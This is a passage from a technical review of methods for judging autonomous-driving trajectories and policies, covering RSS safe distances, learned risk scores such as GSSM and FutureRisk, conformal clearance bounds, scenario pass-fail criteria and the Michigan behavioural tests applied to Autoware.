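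Rules can conflict. Suppose a car must break one rule by passing a cyclist at 0.4 metres or another by crossing a solid line to pass at 1.5 metres. A rulebook resolves this by ranking the rules. The reviewer compares the two trajectories on the highest-ranked rule first and uses lower ones only to break ties. If clearance to cyclists ranks above lane markings, the wider pass is better, however far it crosses the line. By contrast, in a weighted sum such as the one inside NAVSIM's score, enough credit for progress or comfort could make up for a poor time to collision.

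*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the approach to trajectories with uncertain outcomes. A ranking identifies the better of two trajectories, but both may be unacceptable, so to accept or reject a policy, the tester must also decide which violations make a drive a fail.

### How small a change would have caused a crash

Another way to measure a margin is by how differently another road user would have had to move for a collision to happen. Cai Huang and Kurniawati (2021) proposed such a measure, the Safe-Kamikaze Distance, in *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars*. They wanted a rating that buyers could compare, like the New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) safety ratings for new cars.

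The method starts with a path on which a pedestrian crosses safely in front of the car. A planning program then searches for paths close to this one on which the pedestrian collides with the car, called "kamikaze" paths. It plans under uncertainty because its model of how the car will react is imperfect. To measure the distance $D$ between two paths, the method matches their points in order so that the largest separation between matched points is as small as possible. $D$ is that largest separation, known as the discrete Fréchet distance. The score is the average of $D$ over all pairs of safe and colliding paths. A high score means the pedestrian would have had to move quite differently to get hit.

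Cai Huang and Kurniawati first tested simple controllers that began to brake at nine different distances. Earlier braking raised the score and lowered the collision rate. They then tested a learned controller in CARLA with two sets of pedestrian paths. It had no collisions in either set, so by collision count it was equally safe in both, but it scored 2.31 on computer-generated paths and 5.70 on paths from recordings of real pedestrians.

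The difference is hard to interpret, because the experimenters also adjusted the simulated car's size and dynamics to fit the real recordings. Scores for different cars are comparable only if the tester uses the same pedestrian paths and settings. Each set had only five safe paths, all in one crossing scenario.

The paper also proves a bound. If the average distance is δ, the probability that a safe path lies within a small distance η of its colliding partner is at most

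$$\frac{Var(D) + 2\eta\delta}{Var(D) + \delta^2}.$$

The bound is loose. For η = 0.1, the variances implied by the published confidence intervals give a limit of about 21% for the first set and 15% for the second. Cai Huang and Kurniawati expect the variance to shrink as they sample more paths, but more samples only make the estimate of the average more precise and don't reduce the variance of the paths themselves.

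### A monitor for Autoware's controller

A runtime monitor checks a system's behaviour against stated conditions at each step. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, built one for Autoware, an open-source driving system. It monitors a conventional, non-learned controller, which steers toward a point on the planned path and corrects the speed with a standard feedback formula.

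Ishii first used a proof assistant to verify a simplified model of the car. He proved that if certain conditions on position, steering and acceleration hold, the car stays within a set distance of an arc to its next target point and arrives at the right speed. The monitor then checks whether the real software met those conditions. If it did, the proof applies to that stretch of driving. Ishii ran the monitor on logs after the drives, though he considers it light enough to run during them.

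He generated 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and ran them in two simulators. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the car met all the conditions and reached the target point in 83.9% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one. At every tolerance tested, the car reached its target in every stretch where it met all the conditions, as the proof predicts.

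This monitor checks only how closely the car follows its planned path. A car could follow a path straight through a group of pedestrians with an error of a few centimetres and pass the check. The method could still help with learned policies, since most of them send a planned path to a separate controller. A reviewer could use it to check whether the controller had followed the plan, but would need the measures of distance and time to other road users to judge the plan itself.

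### Who chooses the thresholds

The main objection to trajectory review is that the reviewer's thresholds and assumptions determine the verdict. When Ishii tightened the position tolerance from 0.2 to 0.05 metres, the share of successful stretches in the simpler simulator fell from 83.9% to 63.9%, although the car's driving had not changed. The RSS distance in the car-following example is even more sensitive to such choices. Only the two braking assumptions vary in the table.

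| Follower's braking | Lead car's braking | Safe distance | Gap of 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 17.5 m | passes |
| 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 27.25 m | fails |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 33.5 m | fails |
| 4 m/s² | unlimited | 39.75 m | fails |
| 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 65.5 m | fails |

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how RSS copes with variation in vehicles, road geometry and the environment. It finds that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety, and that allowing for the worst case may greatly restrict what the car can do. In the last row, for example, a follower that allows for a slippery patch has to leave 65.5 metres, and in city traffic other cars would keep moving into that space.

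According to *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, the RSS formula also fails to cover a follower that can brake harder than the car ahead. Suppose the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 3 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula gives 7.1 metres because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. But the cars come closest while both are still moving, and the follower needs 8.75 metres to avoid contact. A follower 8 metres behind would therefore satisfy the formula and still hit the lead car.

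Defenders of RSS reply that the assumptions are at least explicit, so an authority can set them before the test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should fix the parameters, with different values for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads. Slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, present RSS as a technology-neutral benchmark for regulators. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* page lists a 2019 Chinese industry standard that bases its definitions of safe distance and proper response on RSS. Publishing the parameters protects trajectory review in the same way that a fixed pass condition protects a route test.

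Mobileye has also argued that the rules apply broadly. *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies them to 37 types of situation that precede about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes in US data from 2004. This is a reasonable check on the rules' scope, but it is the company's own analysis, and it covers crashes by human drivers, while a learned policy may crash in other ways.

Pass rates depend on a threshold too. A test that fails a car only on contact sets the limit at zero metres, which few people would choose for passing a cyclist. Authorities in several countries already fine human drivers based on a trajectory measure, time headway, which is the time a follower needs to reach the lead car's present position. In the example, time headway is 1.3 seconds at 20 metres and 0.3 seconds at 5 metres.

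A tester can also publish the measured values with the verdict, so that others can apply their own limits. Some comparisons do not depend on the limits. For example, the drive with the 5-metre gap is worse than the other on every measure in the first table. Not every pair of drives can be ranked this way, because the measures can disagree. The two cars at 30 m/s with 2 metres between them look safe on TTC, but their gap is far below the RSS distance of about 79 metres under the original parameters.

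Luo and colleagues object that a fixed TTC limit may not match the margin a situation needs. A TTC of 1.5 seconds may be ample in a slow queue but far too short at motorway speed. An authority could set a separate limit for each kind of situation, but it would need data on how often drives with a given margin end in a crash, because the formulas for TTC, PET and required deceleration do not contain that information.

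## Learned and statistically calibrated trajectory scores

Some researchers train a network to estimate the required margin from recorded driving instead of setting a separate time-to-collision (TTC) limit for each kind of situation.

Improving the formula is an alternative to learning a score. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) argues that TTC treats an encounter as closing along one line, although avoiding a collision is a two-dimensional problem. It proposes measuring the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. This measure has no tuned parameters, but someone still has to choose the acceleration above which an encounter counts as too risky.

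A verdict is harder to check when it depends on a learned score. A developer whose car breaks the RSS rule on safe distance can recompute that distance from two speeds and four published parameters, and can dispute any of those values. If a network supplies the distance instead, the developer can only run the network again and get the same answer.

### Learning which gaps are normal

*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026) describes the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM), which uses a network trained on everyday driving without any crash records. The network takes the context of an encounter, such as the speeds, headings and sizes of the two road users, and outputs the distribution of distances that drivers normally keep in that context. The basic version has 773,286 parameters.

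The score measures how unusual the actual distance *s* is. Let *P* be the share of normal distances in that context that are greater than *s*. In *n* encounters of the same kind, the chance that all the distances exceed *s* is $P^n$. GSSM is the logarithm of the *n* at which this chance falls to one half:

$$GSSM = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln P}\right)$$

If half of drivers keep a larger distance, *n* is 1 and the score is 0. If 99% do, *n* is about 69 and the score is 1.8. At 99.9%, *n* is about 693 and the score is 2.8.

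Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, object that the rarity of a manoeuvre is not a measure of its danger. If most drivers on a motorway tailgate, for example, a network trained on their driving would treat tailgating as normal and give it a low score, while an odd but harmless manoeuvre could get a high one.

Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM on recordings from SHRP2, a US study that fitted instruments to the cars of more than 3,300 drivers between 2010 and 2013. Their test set had 110 crashes, 2,481 near-crashes and 3,777 periods of safe driving. They trained the version in the main comparison only on lane changes filmed by drones on German motorways, so the roads and recording equipment differed between training and testing.

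A warning system can catch more dangerous events (higher recall) if it accepts more false alarms (lower precision). The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off, and a perfect measure scores 1. GSSM scored 0.900, and four older formulas scored between 0.700 and 0.842. At GSSM's most accurate setting, its median warning came 2.6 seconds before impact or closest approach. Two of the older formulas warned roughly 0.2 seconds earlier but were less accurate.

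Near-crashes make up 96% of the dangerous events in this test. SHRP2 defines a near-crash as a situation that requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so the result mainly shows that GSSM's results match human annotators' judgments of close calls. The annotations don't identify which road user the car was in conflict with. Jiao and colleagues inferred this from a vote among the four older formulas and several versions of GSSM, and kept only events where the vote clearly favoured one road user. This reduced the test set from 4,875 events to 2,591, and the crashes from 282 to 110. Encounters on which the measures disagree are therefore probably under-represented.

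Li and colleagues, a separate group, compared GSSM with three of the same formulas. They required each measure to catch at least 90% of the dangerous sequences and recorded its best precision. On the 100-Car study, an older US collection, GSSM's precision was 97.2%, close to the 98.1% for time advantage, a predicted form of post-encroachment time. On crashes from SHRP2, GSSM's precision was 93.7%, compared with 75.6% for the best older formula. These results support GSSM on real crashes, although its advantage depends on the data.

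Li and colleagues also trained a score of their own on pairs of moments, one of which they took to be more dangerous. If the network gives the two moments scores $R_a$ and $R_b$, the modelled probability that the first is more dangerous is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_a - R_b)}}.$$

Some pairs contain an earlier and a later moment before a crash, and others contain one moment from a conflict and one from calm driving. A third kind contains a recorded moment and a version of it made more dangerous, for example by shortening the gap. Nobody has to assign a number to the danger of any single moment.

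On SHRP2 crashes, this score was about as precise as GSSM at 90% recall, but it could warn 6.0 seconds ahead on average, compared with 2.6 for GSSM, while keeping precision at 90% or more. The safe sequences in the 100-Car data excluded braking above 1.5 m/s², so the task there was to tell conflicts from calm driving. A reviewer in an acceptance test has to judge many drives between the two. Li and colleagues also found that a network trained only on simulated conflicts performed close to chance on real ones, so a score learned in a simulator may not work on the road.

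### How FutureRisk builds its score

Luo and colleagues propose FutureRisk, a score that starts from a physical formula and limits how far learning can change the result. It works retrospectively, dividing four seconds of recorded motion into 20 steps and scoring the encounter with each nearby road user.

The formula estimates how much time the driver needs to respond safely:

$$\tau = t_{react} + \frac{v_{close}}{a_{avail}} + \epsilon$$

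Here $t_{react}$ is the reaction time, $v_{close}$ the closing speed, $a_{avail}$ the available braking and ε an allowance for uncertainty. If the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the available braking 4 m/s² and the allowance 0.25 seconds, a car closing at 5 m/s needs 0.5 + 5/4 + 0.25 = 2 seconds. In the earlier car-following example, the drive with the 20-metre gap has a TTC of 4 seconds, twice this requirement, and the drive with the 5-metre gap has a TTC of 1 second, half of it.

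A network then adjusts the required time to the context, but can at most double or halve it. It also estimates a spread around the adjusted value, which turns the single figure into a probability distribution. The bound rules out absurd values, but in the example the network could still set the requirement anywhere between 1 and 4 seconds, which is the whole range between the two drives.

Another part of the network estimates when a critical event occurs. Luo and colleagues define this as a collision, or the first moment when either party brakes or swerves harder than in 95% of the recorded moments for that type of encounter. For each step *k*, the network outputs $q_k$, the probability that the event happens in that step if it has not happened before. The probability that it has happened by step *k* is then

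$$F_k = 1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\dots(1-q_k).$$

This part has its own training labels, so its estimate does not rest on the required time.

FutureRisk takes the probability that the critical event has happened by each possible required time, weights it by the probability of that required time, and adds the results. Suppose the required time is 1 second with probability 0.3 and 2 seconds with probability 0.7, and the probabilities that the event has happened by those times are 0.1 and 0.4. The risk is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31. A high value means that the event will probably happen before the driver can deal with it. In the full method, the physical estimate changes from step to step, so the weights need not sum to one, and the result is a score rather than a true probability.

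A final learned correction can multiply or divide the odds by up to $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a risk of 0.10 can move to anywhere from 0.015 to 0.45. Luo and colleagues report that roughly 70% of each score comes from the physical estimate. This overstates the role of the physics, because they compare the final correction with the value before it, which already includes the adjusted required time and the learned event times.

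Finally, FutureRisk combines the risks $R_j$ from all *J* road users:

$$R = 1 - (1-R_1)(1-R_2)\dots(1-R_J)$$

One road user with a risk of 0.05 gives a trajectory a score of 0.05, and ten such road users give it 0.40. Luo and colleagues therefore compare trajectories only within the same scenario, with the same road users around the car. An acceptance test with a single pass mark for all scenarios would penalise cars for driving in busy streets.

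### How well FutureRisk tracks danger

Luo and colleagues first tested whether FutureRisk gives higher scores to trajectories that end in a collision. They used DeepAccident, a simulated dataset with 8,279 four-second trajectories, and held back 1,656 for the test. They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of collisions caught against the share of false alarms at every threshold. AUROC is the probability that FutureRisk gives a randomly chosen trajectory with a collision a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

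The second column of results covers the 6,630 trajectories without a collision. It gives the rank correlation between each score and evasive severity, the hardest braking or swerving by either party.

| Measure | AUROC against collisions | Correlation with evasive severity |
|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.276 |
| TTC with motion projected forward | 0.685 | 0.274 |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.667 | −0.093 |
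| GSSM | 0.567 | 0.070 |
| RSS | 0.529 | 0.363 |

FutureRisk orders about four pairs in five correctly. RSS predicts collisions little better than guessing, though its purpose is to define when a car has to respond. FutureRisk had an advantage in this test because it used the whole recorded window, including any impact, while RSS and GSSM work from the state at each moment. Its AUROC therefore does not measure how well it forecasts.

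FutureRisk also had an advantage on DeepAccident because Luo and colleagues trained it on other trajectories from that dataset, but applied GSSM as its developers had released it. On 3,679 trajectories from Bench2Drive, a dataset neither model was trained on, FutureRisk scored 0.827, GSSM 0.817 and RSS 0.662. Bench2Drive has no recorded collision labels for these trajectories, so the comparison used a geometric test of whether the vehicles overlapped. The small difference between FutureRisk and GSSM suggests that much of GSSM's deficit on DeepAccident came from the unfamiliar data. Given these results and those on SHRP2, GSSM seems useful on real driving but unreliable when a tester moves it to a new simulator without checking it first.

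RSS tracks evasive severity better than FutureRisk on DeepAccident, even though Luo and colleagues derived some of FutureRisk's training labels from the same braking and swerving signal. FutureRisk does better on Bench2Drive, scoring 0.436 to RSS's 0.295. Severity is also an imperfect reference, because a driver who fails to brake when necessary gets a low value.

When Luo and colleagues removed training on critical events, AUROC on DeepAccident rose from 0.793 to 0.821, but the correlation with severity dropped from 0.276 to 0.082. A tester who wants to predict collisions would therefore choose a different version from one who wants to rank close calls. With the physical estimate left unadjusted, the method's AUROC was 0.731. The learned adjustment and spread raised this to 0.764. The last correction, which is the hardest step to interpret, raised it to 0.793 and accounted for nearly half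 of the total gain.

FutureRisk responds smoothly to small changes. Luo and colleagues took one collision and shifted the car's path sideways in small steps, up to 6 metres. A score based on TTC fell from 1 to 0 between two positions 2 centimetres apart, while FutureRisk changed by at most 0.019 per step. But its score changed by only 0.19 over the whole range, so the collision and a pass with ample clearance received fairly similar scores. That makes it hard to choose a threshold between them.

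The comparison of planners is much too small to support a ranking. Luo and colleagues scored the planned paths of four networks on 15 clips of one accident scenario from Bench2Drive, or 13 clips for the camera-based TCP. The other road users kept their recorded motion. TCP ranked first and AD-MLP second on both FutureRisk and the collision rate. AD-MLP receives no camera images and drives far worse than UniAD and VAD in Bench2Drive's closed-loop tests, so a safe-looking plan in these clips evidently does not imply competent driving.

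VAD had a lower collision rate than UniAD but a higher mean risk, 0.423 compared with 0.382. Almost all of this gap came from one clip. UniAD collided after 0.6 seconds and scored 0.962. VAD had no contact within four seconds but came within 3.4 metres of another road user while closing at about 4 m/s, and it scored 0.975. Without this clip, VAD's mean is 0.383, almost equal to UniAD's. FutureRisk's high score for VAD's approach is justified, since at that speed contact would follow in less than a second, but scoring the approach above an actual collision is harder to defend.

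### A lower bound on clearance

Statistical calibration takes the planner's prediction as it is and subtracts an allowance based on how wrong its predictions were in past drives. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) uses conformal prediction to obtain a lower bound on clearance in metres.

They took 300 driving sessions from nuPlan, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and used one planning moment per session. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, proposed 15 paths of four seconds, and a fixed procedure selected one. From a forecast of the other road users' motion, Chang and Ahmed computed the predicted clearance *m*, the smallest distance between the car and anyone else. The recording then showed where the others actually went, which gave the realised clearance *d*. The overestimate is *m* −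 *d*. (In the calibration they use a slightly conservative formula for *d*, which keeps the bound valid for the exact distance.)

They did this for 150 randomly chosen sessions and sorted the overestimates. For a target of 90%, the correction *q* is the value at rank

$$\lceil 151 \times 0.9 \rceil = 136.$$

For a new plan, the certified minimum clearance is *m* − *q*. If the new session comes from the same population as the other 150, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 151 ranks, so the chance that it does not exceed *q* is at least 136/151, or just over 90%. This holds even if the forecast is bad, but a bad forecast makes the correction *q* large. With a correction of 1.43 metres, a predicted clearance of 2 metres gives a certified minimum of 0.57 metres.

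Chang and Ahmed then tested the bound on the other 150 sessions. Coverage is the share of sessions in which the realised clearance was at least as large as the bound. A plan counts as certified if its bound is zero or more, which means no contact.

| Predicted clearance | Target | Correction | Coverage | Certified plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Mean of the worst 10% of forecasts | 90% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% |
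| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% |
| Mean of the worst 10% of forecasts | 95% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% |

The mean of the worst forecasts is already pessimistic, so it needs almost no correction, and more plans are certified. All four versions met their target.

The guarantee is an average over all sessions. If a pedestrian crosses in one session in ten, the bound could fail in all of those sessions and hold in the rest, and the 90% guarantee would still be true. The guarantee also does not apply to certified plans as a group. With the pessimistic forecast and the 90% target, only three of the 150 test sessions had a certified plan that would have overlapped a recorded road user.

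When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for the single forecast ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore. With only 50 calibration sessions per city, a few large errors can produce this difference. Still, a bound calibrated on a mixture of cities does not guarantee 90% coverage in any one of them, and a new city would need its own calibration sessions. The developer also has to settle the whole planning procedure before calibration, and recalibrate if the policy is retrained.

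The guarantee does not extend to closed-loop driving. During calibration, the car never drives the selected path, and other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the plan is. After many plans in closed loop, the situations may no longer resemble the calibration sessions. A 10% error allowance for one plan per session also gives little assurance about the roughly 108 consecutive plans per scenario in Chang and Ahmed's closed-loop tests (5,409 replanning steps across 50 scenarios).

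In those scenarios, Chang and Ahmed replaced the planner's choice only when its predicted clearance was negative and a better candidate existed. The mean minimum clearance rose from 1.223 to 1.238 metres, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the official nuPlan score fell slightly from 0.9437 to 0.9403. This version did not use the calibrated correction, and they claim no closed-loop guarantee. To get one, they would have to calibrate the complete policy on many separate drives, treating each whole drive as one unit.

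### When direct geometry is enough

Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReferee*, question whether a safety verdict needs learning at all. A few lines of code can detect a collision by checking whether the car's outline overlaps another vehicle's, but on the road the locations of everything around the car must first be estimated. They therefore train a network to predict two maps from camera images, one of the drivable area and one of the space that vehicles occupy, and apply fixed geometric rules to those maps.

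A learned checker received the same predicted map, candidate path and motion data as the geometric rules. It was trained on 66,385 paths labelled by the official evaluator of NAVSIM, the re-simulation benchmark. In each of 12,146 scenes, the learned checker and the rules each decided whether to replace the policy's first path with a second one. NAVSIM's extended score, which runs from 0 to 100, differed between them by −0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.15 to +0.14), and they chose the same path in 83.4% of scenes. In a separate test with more sampling, the learned checker improved the score by 0.07 points when trained on a tenth of the labels and by 0.27 points when trained on all of them. The geometric rules, which use no labels, improved it by 0.35 points.

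This result is expected because the evaluator's labels for collisions and road departures come from geometric rules. On these faults, a network could at best reproduce a calculation that the other checker carried out directly.

Direct geometric checks still make mistakes when their input is coarse. Yu and colleagues check the car's four corners and centre on a grid of 0.4-metre cells. On 5,300 paths from scenes that the policy had failed, their rules agreed with the official evaluator in 91.0% of decisions, while calling every path safe would have agreed in 73.5%. Even with the true maps, the rules caught only 79% of the collisions and 63% of the departures from the drivable area. Predicted maps added further error, changing the measured clearance to the road edge by 0.5 metres on average. In a simulator, the tester can avoid both problems by using exact positions and full outlines.

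*DriveReferee* covers only collisions and leaving the drivable area. There is no agreed formula for how much room a cyclist needs or how early a car should brake for a hidden pedestrian, and GSSM and FutureRisk try to fill this gap with data. A tester can therefore compute collisions, departures from the drivable area and distances directly, and use a learned score only to judge whether a distance was enough. The developer of a rejected policy could then dispute only that judgement.

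## The case for combining tests, reference drivers and safety cases

Advocates of combining evidence would not certify a policy on a clean test record or a trajectory review alone. They also want to know how a competent human driver would have done in the same situations, and how the developer justifies applying the test results to the streets where the car will drive. Whether this works better than a single score depends on the rule used to combine the results into one decision.

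### Fixed rules and tolerable risks

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) sets out such a rule for MUSICC, a British database of test scenarios meant for type approval. It starts from five requirements: an automated car should never cause a collision, and it should allow for unreasonable behaviour by others, obey traffic rules, leave reasonable safety margins and be considerate.

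Some requirements are prescriptive rules, which the car must always keep. If everyone else behaves reasonably, one collision in one run fails the whole system, and so does one broken traffic rule. Other requirements concern risk, because even a good driver cannot avoid every crash that someone else starts, and most drivers will briefly get closer to the car ahead to avoid braking hard. For these requirements, the tester records how serious each run's outcome was, and the verdict depends on how often serious outcomes occur.

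A single run cannot show how often something happens. If a policy passes a cyclist too closely once, it may do so in one pass out of ten or one out of ten million, and an authority might tolerate only the rarer habit. Myers and Saigol therefore work out a tolerable rate for each kind of scenario. Let λ be the highest rate, per hour of driving, at which the authority will accept outcomes of a given severity or worse, and let *e* be the number of times per hour that the scenario occurs. The tolerable share of runs is

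$$l = \frac{\lambda}{e}.$$

If the authority accepts one serious collision per million hours and the scenario occurs ten times an hour, the acceptable share of runs that end in a serious collision is one in 10 million. If the scenario occurs once in 100 hours, the share is one in 10,000. Without the words "or worse", a car about to fail on its safety margins could pass by having a collision instead.

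Because the limit applies to each kind of scenario separately, the total harm it permits grows with the number of kinds. If the limit is one serious collision per million hours, fifty kinds of scenario can together produce up to fifty collisions per million hours without any of them exceeding it. The authority has to settle the list of scenarios before it chooses the limit, or splitting the same scenarios into more kinds will permit more harm.

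Even with a limit in place, test results may not establish whether a policy meets it. Myers and Saigol work through a scenario that occurs on most journeys, with a tolerable rate of one severe outcome in 10 million runs. A policy with exactly that rate would complete 10 million runs without a severe outcome 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length does not prove a policy safe enough. Proving it by the zero-failure bound would take about 30 million clean runs. Two severe outcomes in 10 million runs is twice the tolerable rate, but a policy at the limit would have two or more 26% of the time, so this result does not prove a policy unsafe either. (The 18% that Myers and Saigol give is the chance of exactly two.) The same policy would still have three or more 8% of the time.

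With zero to three severe outcomes, the tester can prove neither safety nor danger at the usual 5% level. All four results therefore lead to rejection if the developer has to prove that the policy is safe enough, and to acceptance if the authority has to prove that it is not. An authority has to decide who bears the burden of proof whichever score it uses, and it should do so openly before the test.

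Myers and Saigol suggest putting more runs into the harder scenarios, where failures are more likely, and counting milder outcomes, such as lost safety margins, when severe ones are too rare to measure. They base the second suggestion on a principle from workplace safety that minor accidents rise and fall with major ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that this link holds for near misses on the road, so a procedure that relies on margins is open to the same doubt. Myers and Saigol also do not define the margins, such as how much room is enough to overtake a cyclist.

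### A driving exam and a simulated town

A team at the University of Michigan assesses a car's basic skill separately from how often it crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a Driver Licensing Test, modelled on the exam that human drivers take, and a Driving Intelligence Test, in which the car drives whole laps through simulated traffic. The revised version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), describes the method and renames the Driver Licensing Test the Behavioral Competency Test.

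The exam covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or to a pedestrian on a crosswalk. For most of them, the team grades each test case by how hard the car has to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. For cut-ins, they took 11,701 examples from a public dataset. A case that needs braking of less than 0.27 m/s² is trivial, and one that needs more than 7.06 m/s² is impossible on a dry road. The team draws its cases from between these limits, with more from the difficult end. The exam has 783 cases in all, and the car drives each one three times. If it collides even once, it fails that skill and the whole exam.

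*Part I* assigns a confidence level to each skill the car passes. The calculation assumes that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar cases, and that this neighbourhood of similar cases shrinks as the case gets harder. The tester adds cases until the neighbourhoods cover enough of the possible situations. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure inside a neighbourhood to zero. Their 95% confidence therefore depends on an assumption about how smoothly the car's behaviour varies. It differs from the 95% in the zero-failure bound, which after 36 independent clean cases would only put the failure rate below about 8%.

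The team's own lap test gives a reason to doubt this assumption for complex software. In one small roundabout, the tested car stopped and stayed stuck only when another car entered at a particular relative position, so a tester who tried a slightly different position would have passed it.

For the lap test, the team simulated Mcity, the university's test track, which has six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. The simulated human drivers sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle. The team adjusted how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembled real records. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 on Michigan roads. This tuning makes the close match weaker evidence of realism than it looks.

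At three crashes per million miles, nearly all simulated driving would be uneventful. The team therefore makes other drivers behave dangerously far more often than in reality and corrects for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If a sequence of events *x* has probability *P(x)* in real traffic and *q(x)* in the altered simulation, each crash counts with the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}.$$

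Suppose real drivers make a certain dangerous cut-in once in 100,000 encounters and the simulator raises this to once in 100. In 10,000 simulated encounters there will be about 100 such cut-ins. If the tested car crashes in 20 of them, each crash counts as 0.001 of a crash, and the estimated probability of a crash is 20 × 0.001 / 10,000, or two in a million encounters. Observing 20 of these crashes at their natural frequency would take 1,000 times as many encounters. The correction is exact for the simulated traffic, but any error in *P(x)*, the model of how people really drive, carries over into the estimate.

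### What Autoware passed and how it drove

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, which comes from the open-source project whose controller Ishii monitored. Autoware consists of separate modules rather than a single network trained end to end. It also received the true positions of other road users during the tests, so the results cover its decisions but not its perception.

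Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills and failed the 8 listed in the table. The 2025 version gives the number passed as six in its abstract but eight in its introduction, while *Part II* gives six throughout.

| Failed skill | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 71.2% |
| Other vehicle turning left across the car's path | 55.6% |
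| Other vehicle merging into the roundabout | 45.9% |
| Turning right | 32.4% |
| Merging into the roundabout | 6.7% |
| Other vehicle turning right ahead | 2.8% |
| Unprotected left turn | 2.6% |

A collision rate of 2.6% receives the same verdict as one of 78.8%. The lower rate comes from the unprotected left turn, where 7 of 273 runs ended in a collision, so a shorter test could easily have missed the problem.

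Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. The human rate is one crash every 333,000 miles, so Autoware's was about 1,000 times as high. Crash records probably omit many light contacts that a simulator counts, but this could hardly explain such a large difference.

A few thousand miles of ordinary simulation would also have exposed a driver this bad, so this was an easy test of the method. The method is more useful for a policy close to human performance, which would need about a million crash-free miles to show that it matched the human rate. The laps did reveal faults that the 14 skills had not isolated. Besides stopping in the roundabout, Autoware kept going when aggressive drivers took its right of way, and it stopped on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Autoware's developers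 corrected the roundabout fault after the team reported it.

*Part II* also reviews the trajectories of runs without a collision and sorts them by their worst measure into five categories, from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative". Autoware passed the test of responding to a vehicle that drifts into its lane from alongside, with no collision in 108 runs. But the review rated 55 of those runs aggressive, because the gap ahead shrank to less than a fifth of its starting length. In 31 runs the front of the car had already passed the rear of the other vehicle.

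On time to collision (TTC), however, the review rated 71 of the same 108 runs ultra-conservative. Liu and colleagues describe the gap limits as engineering calibrations, and the gap ratio ignores sideways distance, so a reviewer would want to check how far apart the two vehicles were before calling the manoeuvre dangerous. Letting the worst measure decide the rating is cautious, but it gives a poorly chosen measure as much influence as a good one.

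Excessive caution also counts as a fault in the review, because it holds up traffic and can cause another driver to rear-end the car. When following another vehicle, Autoware kept a median headway of 8.5 seconds and a minimum of 5.5, whereas driving manuals recommend about 3.

The trajectories explain the high collision rate in the test with an oncoming vehicle. The car had to move sideways to avoid a crash, but it drifted by no more than 3.4 centimetres in any of the 153 runs. Even so, 44 runs ended without contact, and a pass rate would have counted them as passes.

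None of these ratings affects the exam's verdict, which depends only on collisions. An authority that wanted margins to count would have to limit the share of aggressive runs, much as Myers and Saigol propose limiting how often certain risks may occur.

The team also tried the exam on a real car, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. The car passed all five cases in each of two skills, one involving a vehicle turning left across its path and the other a child-sized dummy stepping into the road. Liu and colleagues present this only as a demonstration that the exam works on a track, and ten passes don't support a stronger conclusion about the car.

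### Comparison with a reference driver

A margin means more when the reviewer knows what a competent driver could have achieved. *Part II* builds a simple reference driver into its use of TTC. For each case, the team calculates the smallest TTC that would occur if the car braked at once, $T_0$, and if it braked after 1.5 seconds, $T_{1.5}$, a typical delay for a surprised human. The car's own smallest value, $T_{min}$, then gets the score

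$$\frac{\ln T_0 - \ln T_{min}}{\ln T_0 - \ln T_{1.5}}.$$

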